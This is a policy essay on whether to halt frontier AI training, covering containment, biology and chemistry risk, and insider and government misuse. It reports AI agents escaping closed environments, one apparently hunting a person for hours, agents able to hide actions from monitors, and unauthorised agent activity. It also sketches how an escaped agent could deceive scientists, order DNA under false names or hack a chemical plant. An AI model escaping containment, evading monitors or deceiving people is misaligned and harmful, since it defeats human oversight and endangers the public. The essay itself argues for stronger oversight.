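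The pauses give more support to a halt that lasts until the training environment is secure. OpenAI stopped work in which models could act on computers, strengthened the barriers and monitoring, and resumed. This is similar to the rule that would allow training only if the weights are adequately secured, except that the barriers must also prevent the model from escaping.

Another reason not to stop all training is that more training can help correct bad dispositions, for instance by rewarding a model for stopping safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in pretraining and to more careful grading in reinforcement learning. A complete halt would prevent developers from applying such methods to new models, although they could still study existing ones.

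The main argument for a longer halt is that OpenAI misjudged when its environment was ready. The September escape came only 23 days after the company restarted its largest run under the new requirements. The escape did little harm, and the model never identified the person it was looking for. But a model with Astra's skills and a more harmful goal might have done much more harm in two and a half hours.

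Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out and reached the live internet. Researchers had given them code and hints, which made the test harder for the defences. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is useful evidence, but a determined agent might find a more difficult route.

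In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood separately found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not checked the repairs. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Given this record, OpenAI's own judgement is a poor basis for deciding when training is safe.

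The environment must also become more secure as models become more capable. OpenAI acknowledges that future models may find other gaps, so a test that contains today's agents doesn't show that the barriers will contain later ones. A sensible rule would require a new escape test, chosen by outsiders, before each major increase in capability. A developer that repeatedly failed would in effect face an open-ended training halt.

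On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something close to a joint halt. He wants developers to agree on a capability ceiling and not to exceed it until they can monitor their models better, regardless of what the models could do for a criminal. One of his proposed measures is how well a model predicts text, but Exame points out that training after pretraining can increase a model's ability without changing that measurement. The misconduct behind the Hugging Face incident grew during reinforcement learning, so a ceiling based on pretraining alone could easily miss the next such case. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

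### Biology and chemistry

A model's answer to a question about viruses in a closed test doesn't infect anyone, because someone would still have to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus, but people still ran the project. Chemical weapons likewise require materials and equipment that a model can't produce by writing text.

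The mismatch argument is therefore much stronger for these weapons. Training a model that can explain how to make a pathogen does no harm by itself if nobody steals the weights and no insider misuses the model. Safeguards, vetted access and secure storage address almost every way that someone with a laboratory could get this information from the model. A halt would prevent a more capable successor, but an attack during training is unlikely even if training continues.

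An escaped agent could try to find the person or laboratory it lacks. It might order DNA under a false name, pay a contract laboratory or deceive a scientist. Each step gives a person or company a chance to notice, and screening DNA orders works against agents as well as human buyers. The agent could also publish instructions. Containment would reduce both dangers, because the agent needs a connection to the outside world for either.

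An agent might also be able to cause chemical harm directly, without making any chemicals, by hacking a plant's control system to release toxic gas. This requires hacking ability, which a test of the model's chemistry knowledge might miss entirely.

A single model may also have several dangerous abilities. If a general-purpose model can help an amateur make a pathogen and can also break out of its environment, the developer needs strong containment during training, whichever trigger the model meets first. A specialised tool that only proposes genetic sequences can't break out this way, so limiting its use and securing its weights should be enough unless the developer can't do both reliably.

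People could become less necessary as laboratories automate more of their work and accept orders over the internet. An error would also be harder to reverse than most cyberattacks, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. Both are reasons to regularly recheck the assumption that a person is needed, but current biological risk still differs from the July break-in, where the agents already had everything they needed.

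### People whom release limits do not bind

A company's staff, its leaders and any government with privileged access can still use a model that is kept inside the company. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reported that Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks or more. During that time, insiders had access to its hacking capabilities while most software makers had no reason to prepare.

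Insiders are few, but they may use versions without safeguards. Five would-be attackers on the staff who faced no safeguards would produce as many expected attacks as the 50 vetted users in the earlier example, even without counting the insiders' knowledge of the company's systems or the extra computing power they could use.

A training halt does little about those five employees, because they keep the existing model. Rules on internal use can restrict them directly. A company could require two people to approve access to an unfiltered version, record every session and limit each employee to the abilities their job requires. OpenAI has taken a related step by monitoring all of Astra's internal use with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. The system checks mainly for misconduct by the model, but such records could also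 help investigators find an employee who had directed an attack.

Leaders are harder to control because the monitoring staff work for them. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before each training run and before internal use, as well as public reports of serious incidents. He would also place independent assessors inside companies and give them the same access as employees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

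Such assessors would help only if they could look where they wanted and report without the leaders' permission. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation of the July incident to one week of events. A leader who planned to misuse a model would have an even stronger reason to restrict the assessors' access, so a rule on internal use should guarantee that access by law.

Companies also have a reason to keep internal restrictions short. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The company's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one advanced model, which shows that a company can restrict its own staff's use of a model without stopping all training.

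A halt has an advantage if the best models never leave the companies. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think some unreleased models may never reach the public. The companies were debating whether to keep future models inside or stop training stronger ones. Each new model kept inside would widen the gap between what insiders and everyone else could do, and a halt would stop that gap from growing. Rules on internal use would have to be very reliable to justify training a long series of models that only insiders could use.

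Misuse by governments is a harder version of the same problem, because a vetting programme can't protect against an abusive government that it has approved as a user. For example, the June executive order offers the American government early access, which an intelligence agency could use to attack foreign computer systems.

Company rules can't bind that government either. Legislators could require warrants and records for later inspection, and limit which agencies may use a model's hacking abilities, but secrecy would make violations hard to detect. A domestic training halt would let the agencies keep their existing models and might exempt military projects. An international halt that covered state projects could at least keep governments from getting stronger models, if inspectors could enforce it.
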